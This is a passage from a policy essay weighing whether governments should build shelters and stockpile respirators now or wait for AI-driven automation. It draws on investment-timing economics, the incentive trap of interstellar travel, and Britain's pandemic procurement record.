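The third column applies to a single shelter, which protects nobody until it is complete, and the last column applies to a stockpile of masks, which protects each worker who has one. If masks arrive at a steady rate from the first day, 40% of the workers have them when the danger arrives. Waiting means that nobody has a mask until year 3, and the share of workers without one falls from 100% to zero over the following year. The weighted window is therefore 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 years.

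For masks, starting now with today's methods is better than waiting, even though the last mask arrives a year later. For a single shelter, waiting is better. A national shelter program falls between these cases, because the design stage protects nobody but each home becomes safer as soon as its own kit works.

The weighting is crude, because a power station with masks for half its operators may not be able to run at half capacity, or at all. Planners could reduce this problem by equipping one site completely before starting on the next.

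### When switching fails

The early start helps most when the new methods can use the work already done. If a share u of that work is still useful, and the changeover itself takes c years, the project finishes in year

3 + c + (1 − 0.6u).

With u = 1 and c = 0, this gives 3.4 years. If all the early work is obsolete (u = 0) and the changeover takes no time, it gives 4 years, the same as waiting, so the government has wasted money but no time. If the changeover took more than 0.6 years, switching would be slower than waiting even if all the early work were useful. But the government could then drop the old project and start again in year 3, as if it had waited.

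In terms of time, starting early is worse than waiting only if something stops the government from switching to faster production later or starting over. A contract might commit it to buying years of output from the old machines. The regulator might have approved only the old design, or the early work might have used up the budget. Officials who have defended a program for three years may also be reluctant to scrap it.

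Owners rarely abandon a project once construction is under way. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, cite data on American commercial construction in which owners abandoned about a third of projects during planning but completed over 99% of those that reached construction. This doesn't prove that owners were unable to stop, since finishing may well have been the sensible choice for most of them, but it suggests that a government should reconsider a project before construction begins.

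### The wait calculation for starships

Interstellar travelers have a harder choice because nobody can upgrade a ship in flight. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left Earth later have already settled there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this problem an incentive trap. As long as travelers expect a faster ship to overtake them, they have a reason to wait, and a civilization could keep postponing the journey.

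Kennedy's "wait calculation" finds the departure date that gives the earliest arrival. The example is Barnard's Star, six light years away, which a ship traveling at 150 kilometers a second would take 12,000 years to reach. According to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the best plan is to wait about 635 years and then make the journey in 145, for a total of 780. The spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams quotes another passage, in which the travelers wait 690 years for a ship that needs only 100. They arrive after 790 years, so the extra wait for a faster ship costs them a decade. (Kennedy gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year. At that rate speed would double every 50 years, but these dates fit a speed that doubles every 100.)

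Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, works out the general rule. If the journey takes τ₀ years today and speed doubles every h years, a traveler who leaves after t years arrives at

t + τ₀ ÷ 2^(t/h).

Waiting helps only if τ₀ is greater than h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44h. Heller estimates that the top speed of vehicles has doubled every 15 years since the first steam locomotive. At that pace, waiting for a faster ship doesn't help once the journey takes less than about 22 years.

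The same rule applies to a five-year defense project whose lead time falls steadily. Delay can help only if the lead time halves every three and a half years or faster. The table compares a project that keeps its original methods, as a starship must, with one that adopts every improvement as it arrives.

| Lead time halves every | Best plan without upgrades | Start now and keep upgrading |
|---|---|---|
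| 5 years | start now, finish in year 5.0 | finish in year 3.8 |
| 2 years | wait 1.6 years, finish in year 4.5 | finish in year 2.9 |
| 1 year | wait 1.8 years, finish in year 3.2 | finish in year 2.2 |

Even when lead times halve every year, the upgradable project that starts now finishes about a year earlier than one that waits for the best time to start. Waiting is attractive for starships mainly because they can't be upgraded. Most defense projects can be upgraded at least partly. For example, a mask factory can buy faster machines, and an installation crew can start using robots halfway through a city.

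Stages that don't get faster don't affect whether starting now or waiting leads to an earlier finish, because they take the same time whenever they begin. In the shelter program, only 38 of the 60 months are spent on stages that can get faster. Waiting would lead to an earlier finish only if the time those stages take halved at least every 26 months.

Kennedy also argues against waiting for a breakthrough. Overall growth is the sum of progress in many sectors, so one discovery is unlikely to change it suddenly, and if growth does change, leaving early may prove to be the better choice. Full automation would be the kind of jump Kennedy considers unlikely, though Binder's calculations are a reason to take it more seriously. But Kennedy's warning about changes in growth also applies if progress falls short, since a traveler who waits 600 years for progress that stops after 100 has lost 500 years.

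A commenter on the blog gave an example where waiting would have worked. The commenter's calculation took a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982, but a $400 home computer could later have finished it in under two hours. But if everybody had waited for better computers, manufacturers would have had no sales to pay for developing them. Makers of elastomeric respirators have a similar problem, because they have little reason to add machines while orders are small. The comparison is imperfect, because general-purpose robots will improve whether or not anyone buys masks.

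### Copper mines and other slow investments

Unlike Kennedy's travelers, who know how quickly ships will improve, a government considering shelters doesn't know when automation will come or how serious the threat will be. Economists have a standard argument that such uncertainty favors waiting. For example, the owner of a copper deposit can't recover the money spent opening a mine if the price of copper then collapses. Waiting lets the owner see how the price moves before spending that money, which is more valuable when the price is more volatile.

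That argument assumes that the mine opens as soon as the owner decides to build it. In their 1996 paper *Investment Lags*, the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied what happens when construction takes years. Marmer and Slade (2018) explain the result in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*. If the price rises, an owner who has waited can't profit until the mine is finished, and by then the best years may be over. If the price falls, an owner who has already started can limit the loss by abandoning the project. Greater uncertainty makes both very high and very low prices more likely, so it makes waiting more costly as well as more informative, and either effect can be larger.

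Marmer and Slade tested this on the opening dates of American copper mines from 1835 to 1986. They found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and that, for many mines, it lowered the price at which owners were willing to go ahead. Because the period was so long, they had to use imperfect stand-ins for some variables. Most studies of companies' overall spending find the opposite, but those mainly measure gradual adjustments, whereas opening a mine is a single large decision.

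*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electric utility that has to add capacity before it knows future demand. When a plant took one year to build, greater uncertainty about demand made the utility wait longer to start building. When a plant took eight years, uncertainty had much less effect, and with plausible numbers, greater uncertainty made the utility start slightly earlier.

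This result has limits. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, uses a version of the Bar-Ilan and Strange model to show that when the delay is long, some uncertainty encourages investment, but a lot of uncertainty still discourages it. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, find that the usual case for waiting fails only if the investor can reverse enough of the project or its value is growing fast enough.

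For a defense, the equivalent of a high copper price is a threat that turns out to be serious. Suppose the first two years of a five-year shelter program cost $300 million, mostly for design and testing, and by the end of them the government will know whether the threat is real. It puts the chance at 20%. If the threat isn't real, it cancels the program and loses the money, so the expected waste is 0.8 × $300 million = $240 million. If the threat is real, the shelters are ready two years earlier than they would have been with waiting. Starting is worthwhile if those two years of protection, in a world where the threat is real, are worth more than

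$240 million ÷ 0.2 = $1.2 billion,

which is less than $4 per American. The answer depends on canceling being cheap. If the government had to pay $30 billion for factories in the first two years and couldn't sell them, the same calculation would give $120 billion.

The example also assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone starts, which is often false. Crouzet and Eberly point out that a pharmaceutical company has to run trials to learn whether a drug works, and that in such cases uncertainty can increase investment. A government might learn about the threat by waiting, but it has to build a shelter to find out how well it works.

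Building times are uncertain too. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor, an example Jeon and Nishihara use, was due to take four years and took 17. In their model, uncertainty about the building time always makes a company invest earlier. Because the company discounts future revenue, it gains more from finishing a year early than it loses from finishing a year late. Something similar is true of a defense against an attack that is equally likely every year. But if an attack is expected around a particular date, finishing two years early might gain very little, while finishing two years late could be a disaster. Starting early is still advisable in that case, but the reason is to leave time for delays.

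### Leaving problems to later AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a broader argument for waiting in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. According to this argument, people should work on alignment now and leave the rest, because superintelligent AI will either be misaligned and take over, so other preparations won't matter, or be aligned and solve the remaining problems itself.

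MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is often right. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, then a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives, because its discoveries will far outnumber the chemist's.

The example fits some of the work on physical defenses. An engineer may spend a year comparing filter layouts by hand when an AI could do the same work in an afternoon two years later. The example fits finished objects less well. A mask made on hand-operated machines will protect its wearer just as well after a robot factory opens, and it reduces the number of masks the factory needs to make. Even in medicine, the argument applies mainly to the search for drug candidates. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up drug development less than fields such as mathematics because drug development needs slow experiments.

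They list several conditions under which people shouldn't leave a problem for later. One is that the problem arrives before AI can deal with it, as hacking by AI already has. Another is that a solution takes years to put in place even with superintelligent help. Their examples of such delays mostly involve people and institutions. Countries may need years to negotiate a treaty, and officials who will make decisions during rapid change need time to learn the background beforehand. Terms of office last for years, so voters or boards may choose the people in charge at the critical moment long before it arrives.

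Physical defenses face institutional delays on top of the time it takes to build factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that procurement rules and worries about data privacy could prevent officials from using advanced AI even when it is available. Changing those rules now would prepare officials to use later AI, so some early work is useful because automation is coming.

They also describe opportunities that disappear. The United States and China might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will develop it first, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Similarly, companies might accept a rule that gives mask factories priority for electrical equipment while it costs them almost nothing, but oppose it once they are competing for scarce transformers.

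Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that speeding up a protective use of AI by even a few months could be crucial if that gets it in place before the danger arrives. In the example of the five-year project, if the danger arrives in year 3.5 instead of year 2, the project that switches methods is finished just in time, while the one that waited leaves people exposed for six months.

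### The best case for waiting

Waiting makes most sense when money, not time, limits how many people a defense can reach. Suppose a government has $10 billion for shelter kits that cost $1,000 per home. It can protect 10 million of the country's 100 million homes now. If automation cuts the price to $100 in five years, the same budget will protect all of them. Let p be the chance that an attack, if one comes, happens before kits bought in year 5 are in place. Buying now protects 10% of homes whenever the attack comes, while waiting protects an average share of 1 − p. Waiting therefore protects more homes on average unless p is above 90%. If the price has only a 50% chance of falling, and the government buys the $1,000 kits in year 5 if it doesn't, waiting is still better unless p is above 82%.

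These prices are invented, but the result is hard to dismiss. It depends on the budget staying fixed, and a frightened enough government might find another $10 billion. It also leaves out the time needed to develop a kit, and no manufacturer could start selling one today at any price. The calculation supports delaying mass production but not design.

Masks are different because the budget needed to cover everyone is small. By RAND's figures, masks for all 16 million vital workers would cost $400 million, or $25 each, if bought without hurry. Waiting therefore can't increase the number of workers protected, but it can save some money. A facepiece with a ten-year shelf life loses a tenth of its life for each year in storage, which comes to about $40 million a year for the whole stock. Filters expire in half the time, so a government that buys everything now and faces no danger until year 6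 will have thrown away a set of filters unused.

Delaying the mask purchase by three years would save about $120 million worth of shelf life, plus some money on the filters and interest. But if the government then had to buy in a hurry, the price would double from RAND's rough estimate, adding $400 million. Waiting would save money only if the government didn't have to rush, or if automation lowered the price enough to offset the added cost of rushing.

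Better designs are another reason to wait. A new mask that fitted almost any face without a fit test would make today's stock a poor purchase, and shelter designs are even less settled. But a better mask will always seem to be a few years away, which is Kennedy's incentive trap again, so a buyer needs to limit how much improvement to wait for.

Money and staff also have other uses. Forethought notes that AI will soon make some current work obsolete, and that leaving such work until AI can do it easily frees people for other things. If only a few dozen engineers understand both airflow and biological threats, their time would be better used building test rooms than doing calculations that AI could soon do. A health department might get more protection this year from monitoring wastewater than from a shelter program. But these alternatives favor waiting only if the money and staff would actually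 go to them. Health agencies that didn't buy masks before 2020 did not necessarily spend the money on something better.

### The date and probability of automation

In the five-year example, automation is certain to arrive in year 3. If it arrives in year A instead, a project that waits for it finishes in year A + 1. A project that starts now and switches when automation arrives finishes in year 1 + 0.8A, or in year 5 if automation arrives after year 5.

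| Automation arrives in | Wait for it | Start now, never switch | Start now and switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | year 2.0 | year 5.0 | year 1.8 |
| Year 3 | year 4.0 | year 5.0 | year 3.4 |
| Year 4 | year 5.0 | year 5.0 | year 4.2 |
| Year 6 | year 7.0 | year 5.0 | year 5.0 |
| Year 10 | year 11.0 | year 5.0 | year 5.0 |

If automation is a year away, starting now finishes the project less than three months sooner, and a government that is unsure of the design could reasonably wait. If it is ten years away, waiting delays completion by six years. For a project that can't switch to automated methods partway through, waiting saves time only if automation arrives within four years.

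Automation may also fail to arrive when people expect it. Suppose there is a probability q that it comes in year 3, and that otherwise the government gives up in year 3 and starts with today's methods, finishing in year 8. The average finishing date with waiting is then

4q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 4q.

Waiting gives an average earlier than year 5 only if q is above 75%. Starting now and switching if possible gives an average of year 5 − 1.6q, which is earlier than waiting at every value of q. At q = 50%, the averages are year 6 for waiting, year 5 for starting without switching and year 4.2 for starting and switching if possible.

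A 75% chance within three years is a demanding requirement. Even Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, allows ten years for it. Defenders need much less than self-sufficient AI, and AI-directed human labor could come sooner, but it would shorten the job by much less than a factor of five. If it only halved the five-year job, a government that waited three years for it would finish in year 5.5, while one that started now and switched to the faster method after three years would finish in year 4.

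The calculation for waiting also assumes that the government stops waiting in year 3. Officials might instead hear that the robots are nearly ready and decide to wait longer. Each extra year of waiting delays completion by a year, so a government that chooses to wait should decide in advance when it will place the order with whatever factories then exist.

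## Which parts of a slow defense to start first

A government that isn't ready to pay for a whole defense can still start some of its stages. The stages worth starting early are those that later automation wouldn't shorten and whose results will still be useful when the rest of the project catches up. Testing a shelter through a winter meets both conditions, because robots can't shorten the winter and designers will still be able to use the measurements years later. Mass-producing shelter kits is a poor candidate, because automated factories could do it much faster and a better design might make the early kits obsolete.

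| Stage | Would automation shorten it? | Does early work keep its value? | Respirators | Shelters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | No | Only if the commitment lasts | Start now | Start now, for design and tests |
| Design | Yes | Partly | Mostly done | Start now, since tests need prototypes |
| Safety and endurance tests | Slightly | Yes | Start now for new valveless models | Start now |
| Standards and approval | Only the paperwork | Yes, if later designs can use them | Keep laboratories open | Start now |
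| Fit tests and trial installations | Slightly | Partly, as staff and designs change | Start now | Start now, on a small scale |
| Bulk manufacture | Yes | For 5 to 10 years (masks) | Start now, in case danger comes first | Wait for a tested design |
| Installation in every home | Yes | While owners maintain the equipment | Not needed | Wait |

Mask production is the main exception to the rule. Automation could greatly speed it up, but masks are cheap enough to buy early in case a dangerous pathogen arrives before production is automated.

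For shelters, the early stages are a small part of the cost but a large part of the time. In the hypothetical 60-month program, funding, design and approval take 30 months. A government that had finished only those stages would have 10 months of work left once robots arrived, instead of 34. If it had to get the production budget approved again, it would have 22 months left. Lawmakers could avoid that delay by agreeing in advance which event or test result releases the money.

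Approvals can go out of date too. If a robot factory uses a different sealant, the regulator may want new tests. Officials can waste less work by first setting a test method and a maximum leakage rate, which can also apply to later designs, and approving particular products afterwards.

### Testing and approval

Test laboratories can become scarce, as they did in Britain in 2020. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's account of how the country bought medical equipment, found that Britain had only one accredited test house for FFP3 masks, the most protective European class of disposable mask. Approving a mask took about 12 weeks on average. Regulators introduced exemptions that cut this to about two weeks, but approval times had risen to five weeks by November 2020.

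The exemptions moved much of the checking to the warehouse, where inspectors had to look for defects and forged certificates in the deliveries. By April 9, about 4.5 million items were waiting for inspection at one distribution center. That July, surgical gowns waited between three months and a year to be tested. More factories would only have lengthened these queues.

Layoffs in April 2025 shut the US government's respirator approval program, which costs $23 million a year, according to ISEA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances Bill Protecting NIOSH RAP Funding*. The government has since restored jobs there, as Textile World's *AMMA Welcomes NIOSH Turnaround as Joint Win* (2026) reported.

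Occupational Health & Safety's *Lawmakers Urge $367 Million for NIOSH Funding* (2026) reported that more than 50 million workers use equipment the program oversees, so the program costs less than 50 cents per worker a year. Keeping it open is one of the cheapest ways to shorten a future lead time.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineer, makes a similar case for weapons in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that once AI can produce plenty of designs, laboratories, test ranges and production lines will be scarce, so the United States should build them before human-level AI arrives. He wants factories that can switch quickly between designs, and steady orders for cheap, short-lived equipment to keep them running.

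Lavelle doesn't estimate how much this would cost or how much time it would save. His argument seems strongest for test facilities, because a chamber that measures leaks can test any shelter design. A flexible production line is riskier, since it may cost more than a specialized one and still lack the tools for a product nobody has designed yet.

### Stock, standby capacity, options and designs

A government can prepare to supply a defense in four ways. It can store finished products. It can pay for standby capacity, meaning factories, tooling and trained staff that are ready to start on short notice. It can buy options, which are contracts that entitle it to a set quantity in an emergency. It can also test and approve designs that any suitable factory could make.

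| Way to prepare | Cost of holding it | Speed in an emergency | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished stock | About $3 a year per worker for reusable masks | Hours if the masks are at the workplace | Products expire, or are hard to get out of storage |
| Standby capacity | Upkeep of idle machines and pay for trained staff | Weeks to restart, then limited by monthly output | Funding stops in quiet years |
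| Purchase options | A fee, usually less than the cost of storage | As fast as the supplier can deliver | All customers call at once |
| Tested designs | Mostly testing and record-keeping | Weeks for aprons, months for masks | Factories lack materials, tools or approval |

The $3 estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which proposes that employers receiving federal emergency-preparedness money have access to at least one reusable respirator per critical worker. For RAND's 16 million vital workers, this would cost $48 million a year, less than 5% of the $1 billion that the US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response budgeted this year for the Strategic National Stockpile (ASPR, 2026).

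Reusable masks also need only 1.5% of the warehouse space of the equivalent disposables. One reusable mask can last a worker through a whole pandemic. The Federation calculates that the 540 million disposable N95s in the national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted 50 million essential workers about ten days, at one mask a day.

Britain's mask stockpile shows how a finished stock can fail. In January 2020 England held 3.8 million masks, but officials expected to confirm only about a third of them as usable by April. Wales had no in-date FFP3 masks. England also kept its whole pandemic stock in one warehouse, so workers had to move pallets to other sites and split them up before hospitals could receive anything. Storing masks at workplaces would avoid that delay, but thousands of employers would have to track expiry dates.

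Standby factories have to make up for a late start with very high output. If they take 30 days to recall staff and restart machines, they have only 49 of the 79 days in RAND's fast scenario, or about 1.6 months, to produce masks. With S masks already in stock and a standby output of r masks a month, equipping everyone by day 79 requires

S + 1.6r = 16 million.

If the country had no masks in storage, factories would have to make 10 million a month, at least 18 times the present US market. Even with standby factories making 1 million a month, it would need 14.4 million in storage. Standby capacity is therefore more useful later in a long emergency, for replacing filters and equipping extra workers, than for supplying the first masks.

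Production capacity is also hard to keep. British manufacturers supplied 82% of the country's demand for protective equipment in the winter of 2020–21, after starting from very little. A supply-chain expert told the inquiry that most of the firms that had switched to making this equipment had probably since gone back to their old business. The Scottish government acknowledged that demand after the pandemic was too low to sustain all the local suppliers. The Federation notes that the US Congress rescinded payments meant to keep American production capacity ready for use.

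Britain's options to buy masks failed when they were needed. Officials had signed "just-in-time" contracts because they seemed cheaper than a larger stock, and checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. The government's buying company activated the contracts on January 31, 2020. Worldwide demand then surged, countries restricted exports, and the suppliers could not provide what they had promised. Checks made in normal months could not show whether suppliers would be able to deliver when every customer wanted masks at once.

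*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, proposes a stronger kind of option, in which private firms would commit part of their capacity to the government, perhaps 10%, in return for guaranteed business in normal times. Regular exercises would test whether they could deliver. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines have promised aircraft and crews to the military since 1951. The military has activated the fleet three times, and airlines must respond within 24 to 48 hours. Participating airlines received between $737 million and $2.1 billion a year in government contracts from 2020 to 2024, though that money also paid for flights.

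The comparison with airlines is limited because their aircraft already exist, and a distant war doesn't make every passenger want more flights the way a pandemic makes every customer want masks. The industry also has to be large for a tenth of it to matter. Ten percent of American elastomeric mask output over 79 days would be at most about 140,000 masks, less than 1% of what the workers RAND classes as vital need. The Harvard proposal covers laboratories, computing, drug development and the manufacture of medicines, where the existing industry is much larger.

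Tested designs are the cheapest preparation and would gain the most from automated factories. In June ASPR (2026) launched a competition with up to $2.04 million in prizes to develop a "digital stockpile", a secure library of manufacturing specifications linked to a network of vetted American factories. Entries were due on August 28, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Innovating Healthcare Resilience* (2026), and the last phase will test the finalists' systems in simulated emergencies. ASPR is still looking for a workable system, so the stockpile can't supply anything yet.

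Britain's experience in 2020 suggests how fast such a network might be. A new government team began recruiting domestic manufacturers in April. The first aprons arrived 25 days after the team formed, but FFP3 masks took until September. Britain never made medical gloves during the pandemic, because it lacked the raw materials and a plant would have needed a lot of money and time. By the time some Welsh firms produced certified equipment, the government had already bought supplies elsewhere. Approved designs and a list of vetted factories would have helped the Welsh firms, but would not have solved the shortage of raw materials for gloves.

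Storing materials or half-finished goods can fill part of this gap. ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) describes a reserve of active drug ingredients that factories can later turn into medicines. ASPR began stocking it at the end of 2025. British officials are considering contracts that would require suppliers of protective equipment to hold stocks of rubber and plastic. The equivalent for masks would be to store filter material and facepiece molds. This would save the time needed to make those items, but not the time needed to find and train staff.

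### Programs funded in 2026

Most current American funding goes to medicines and general medical supplies. The national stockpile's budget rose by $20 million this year, and ASPR's 2027 budget request would keep it about the same. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the national stockpile prioritizes specialized medical products, many of which are hard to buy commercially, while a separate program helps states and localities build their own stocks. States may therefore have to provide more of the ordinary masks themselves, but the Federation reports that many had already begun discarding protective equipment bought in 2020.

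Some programs pay for factories. In August the US government invited proposals for domestic production of nitrile gloves. According to Everglade's *BARDA Nitrile Glove Manufacturing Through BioMaP's NBR RPP* (2026), bidders must plan to install and test the equipment and then demonstrate the plant to the government. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists C$3.5 million for a respirator factory in Winnipeg, under an agreement that runs from February 2026 to March 2029. A three-year wait for one small factory is a good reason to begin before anyone needs its masks.

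None of these programs is for filtered shelters. The research project that RAND proposed would cost little by comparison with the stockpile's yearly budget.

### What AI can already shorten

Today's AI can save more time on design, procurement and permits when more of the delay is desk work. In June 2019, advisers recommended that Britain add 20 million gowns to its stockpile. The responsible board discussed the idea in October, buying began in February 2020, and gowns arrived later that month. AI could have written all the documents in a day, but the board would still not have discussed them until October. Hallett attributes the slow pace to the number of bodies that had to agree and how rarely they met.

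AI could help more with tracking supplies. During the pandemic, British buyers could not easily see how much equipment was in stock or how fast hospitals were using it. Staff from six organizations entered inspection results into a spreadsheet by hand. Software that combined these records could warn officials about expiring masks and suggest orders. It would still need accurate records, and inspectors sometimes had to examine the goods to recognize a forged certificate.

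The clearest measured saving in the British case came from a rule change, the exemptions for mask approval. ASPR (2025) describes an American project that aims for a technical improvement. The company Bright Path plans to make two drugs on equipment that can switch between products with little downtime and generate regulatory documents as it runs. These were expected benefits, not results, and the system may rely more on sensors and process software than on AI.

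Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, argues that a new tool protects nobody until defenders use it. He wants randomized trials that measure how much AI helps expert defenders, like those that measure how much it helps novices in a laboratory. A procurement trial could be cheap, since a government could give AI to half of the buying teams in a preparedness exercise and compare how long each team took to place a sound order.

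### Poor designs and neglected stocks

Starting early can commit a government to the wrong equipment. British planners designed their stockpile for influenza, intending it to last 15 weeks and protect hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. Covid-19 also spread from people without symptoms, and care homes needed equipment that the planners had not intended to provide. The stock also had too few mask sizes, and officials had to increase the number of mask types from 4 to 12 during the pandemic.

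The Federation proposes raising the minimum standard regularly and having employers buy to the new standard when their masks or filters expire, after five or ten years. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, employers would upgrade a tenth of the facepieces each year. If a much better mask appeared, replacing the entire stock early would cost about $400 million at RAND's price for an unhurried purchase. That loss would be acceptable, but a mistake in 100 million shelter kits would cost far more. Builders should therefore try a design in a few hundred homes before anyone orders it for the whole country.

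Late buying can waste even more money. The UK government and devolved administrations spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment during the pandemic, and almost £10 billion of it went to waste. Hallett concludes that better preparation would have saved money and brought equipment to workers sooner.

The objection that governments won't maintain what they buy is harder to answer. Even after 2020, the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were again short of supplies in December 2024 and in June and September 2025. Gloves arrived a year after officials ordered them. The Federation would make employers responsible by attaching the requirement to federal grants, which works only while the grants continue. The 2027 US budget request would end one likely candidate for this requirement, the Hospital Preparedness Program.

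A planner who expects equipment to be neglected should prefer kinds that age slowly. Most of the old N95s that NIOSH tested still filtered well, although CDC's *Considerations for Release of Stockpiled N95s Beyond the Manufacturer-Designated Shelf Life* advised against using expired ones in surgical settings. Straps are a weak point, and a respirator with replacement straps could serve only as an ordinary face mask (AIHA, 2020). A neglected shelter is riskier, because one failed fan can leave everyone inside unprotected.

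Another solution is to rotate the stock by selling the oldest items to ordinary users before they expire and buying new ones. Britain's Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, published in March 2026, includes rotation, but some of the strategy's improvements may not arrive until 2030. Rotation needs enough ordinary users to buy the oldest items. For 16 million reusable masks, this looks feasible at the higher estimates of the American market, but at the lowest estimate almost every reusable mask sold in the country would have to come from the stockpile.
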